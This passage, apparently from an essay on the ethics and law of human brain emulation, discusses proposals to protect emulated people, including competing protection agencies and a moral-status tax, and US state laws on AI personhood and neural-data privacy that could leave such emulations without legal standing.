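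Chomanski makes a similar objection to Sandberg's proposal on hardware. Ordinary people would have to enforce the emulated person's rights, but those rights are needed because ordinary people cannot be trusted with so much power. He treats vulnerability as a matter of degree. It is extreme when a person needs something that only one party can supply and that party can withhold at will. Adding independent suppliers reduces it, so he suggests that emulated people pay competing protection agencies and switch if one fails them. They might also choose between countries that compete for their taxes.

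His plan would suit an emulated person with savings and an outside connection. It would do little for a worker whose wage barely covered hardware, or for a copy held in secret, although he suggests that agencies might find hidden laboratories by monitoring energy use. A volunteer could sign a contract with an agency before the scan, on their own behalf if the emulation will be the same person, or as a gift to the emulation if it won't.

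Bradley and Saad tentatively propose a global moratorium on more advanced systems or, failing that, narrower measures such as bans on particular designs. They also suggest a tax calculated by multiplying two scores, one for how many signs of moral status a system shows and one for how badly its treatment would wrong it if its interests mattered. An accurate human emulation would score near the maximum on the first, so its owner could reduce the tax only by treating it better.

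### Legal personhood and brain data

Some US states have passed laws that could deny an emulated person any legal standing. Idaho's House Bill 720 of 2022 provides that artificial intelligence, animals, inanimate objects and features of the environment "shall not be granted personhood". Utah's House Bill 249 of 2024 forbids government bodies to grant or recognise legal personhood for artificial intelligence. Ohio's House Bill 469, introduced in September 2025, would go further and declare AI systems nonsentient.

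None of these measures was written with emulated people in mind. A lawyer could argue that a mind copied from a human brain is not artificial intelligence, since nobody designed it. That argument would be hard to make under the Ohio bill, which defines AI to include any software that can simulate humanlike cognitive functions. In Idaho and Utah, a court might accept that an emulation is not AI but still class the computer running it as an inanimate object.

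Even in a state with no such law, an emulated person would probably count as software belonging to someone else unless a legislature or court decided otherwise. The volunteer would be legally dead before the scan, so their property would pass to heirs. A volunteer could leave the hardware and data to a trust with instructions to protect the emulation, but human trustees would then hold the power that worries Chomanski.

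Laws on brain data only partly protect a scan. Colorado's House Bill 24-1058, signed in April 2024, and California's Senate Bill 1223, signed in September 2024, added "neural data" to the sensitive information that the states' privacy laws cover. Both define it as information generated by measuring the activity of a person's nervous system. Recordings made while the volunteer was alive would fit that definition, but a scan of a preserved brain measures the structure of an organ that is no longer active.

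Colorado also protects a wider category of "biological data", which includes measurements of the body's composition, but only if someone uses or intends to use the data to identify a person. A company that wanted to run the volunteer's mind could say it had no such purpose. Rules on health or genetic data might cover parts of the scan. But these privacy laws give rights to living residents, and it is doubtful that anyone could exercise those rights for a volunteer who had died. The agreement signed before the scan may therefore protect the emulated person more than any of these statutes, if someone outside the company has the right to enforce it.
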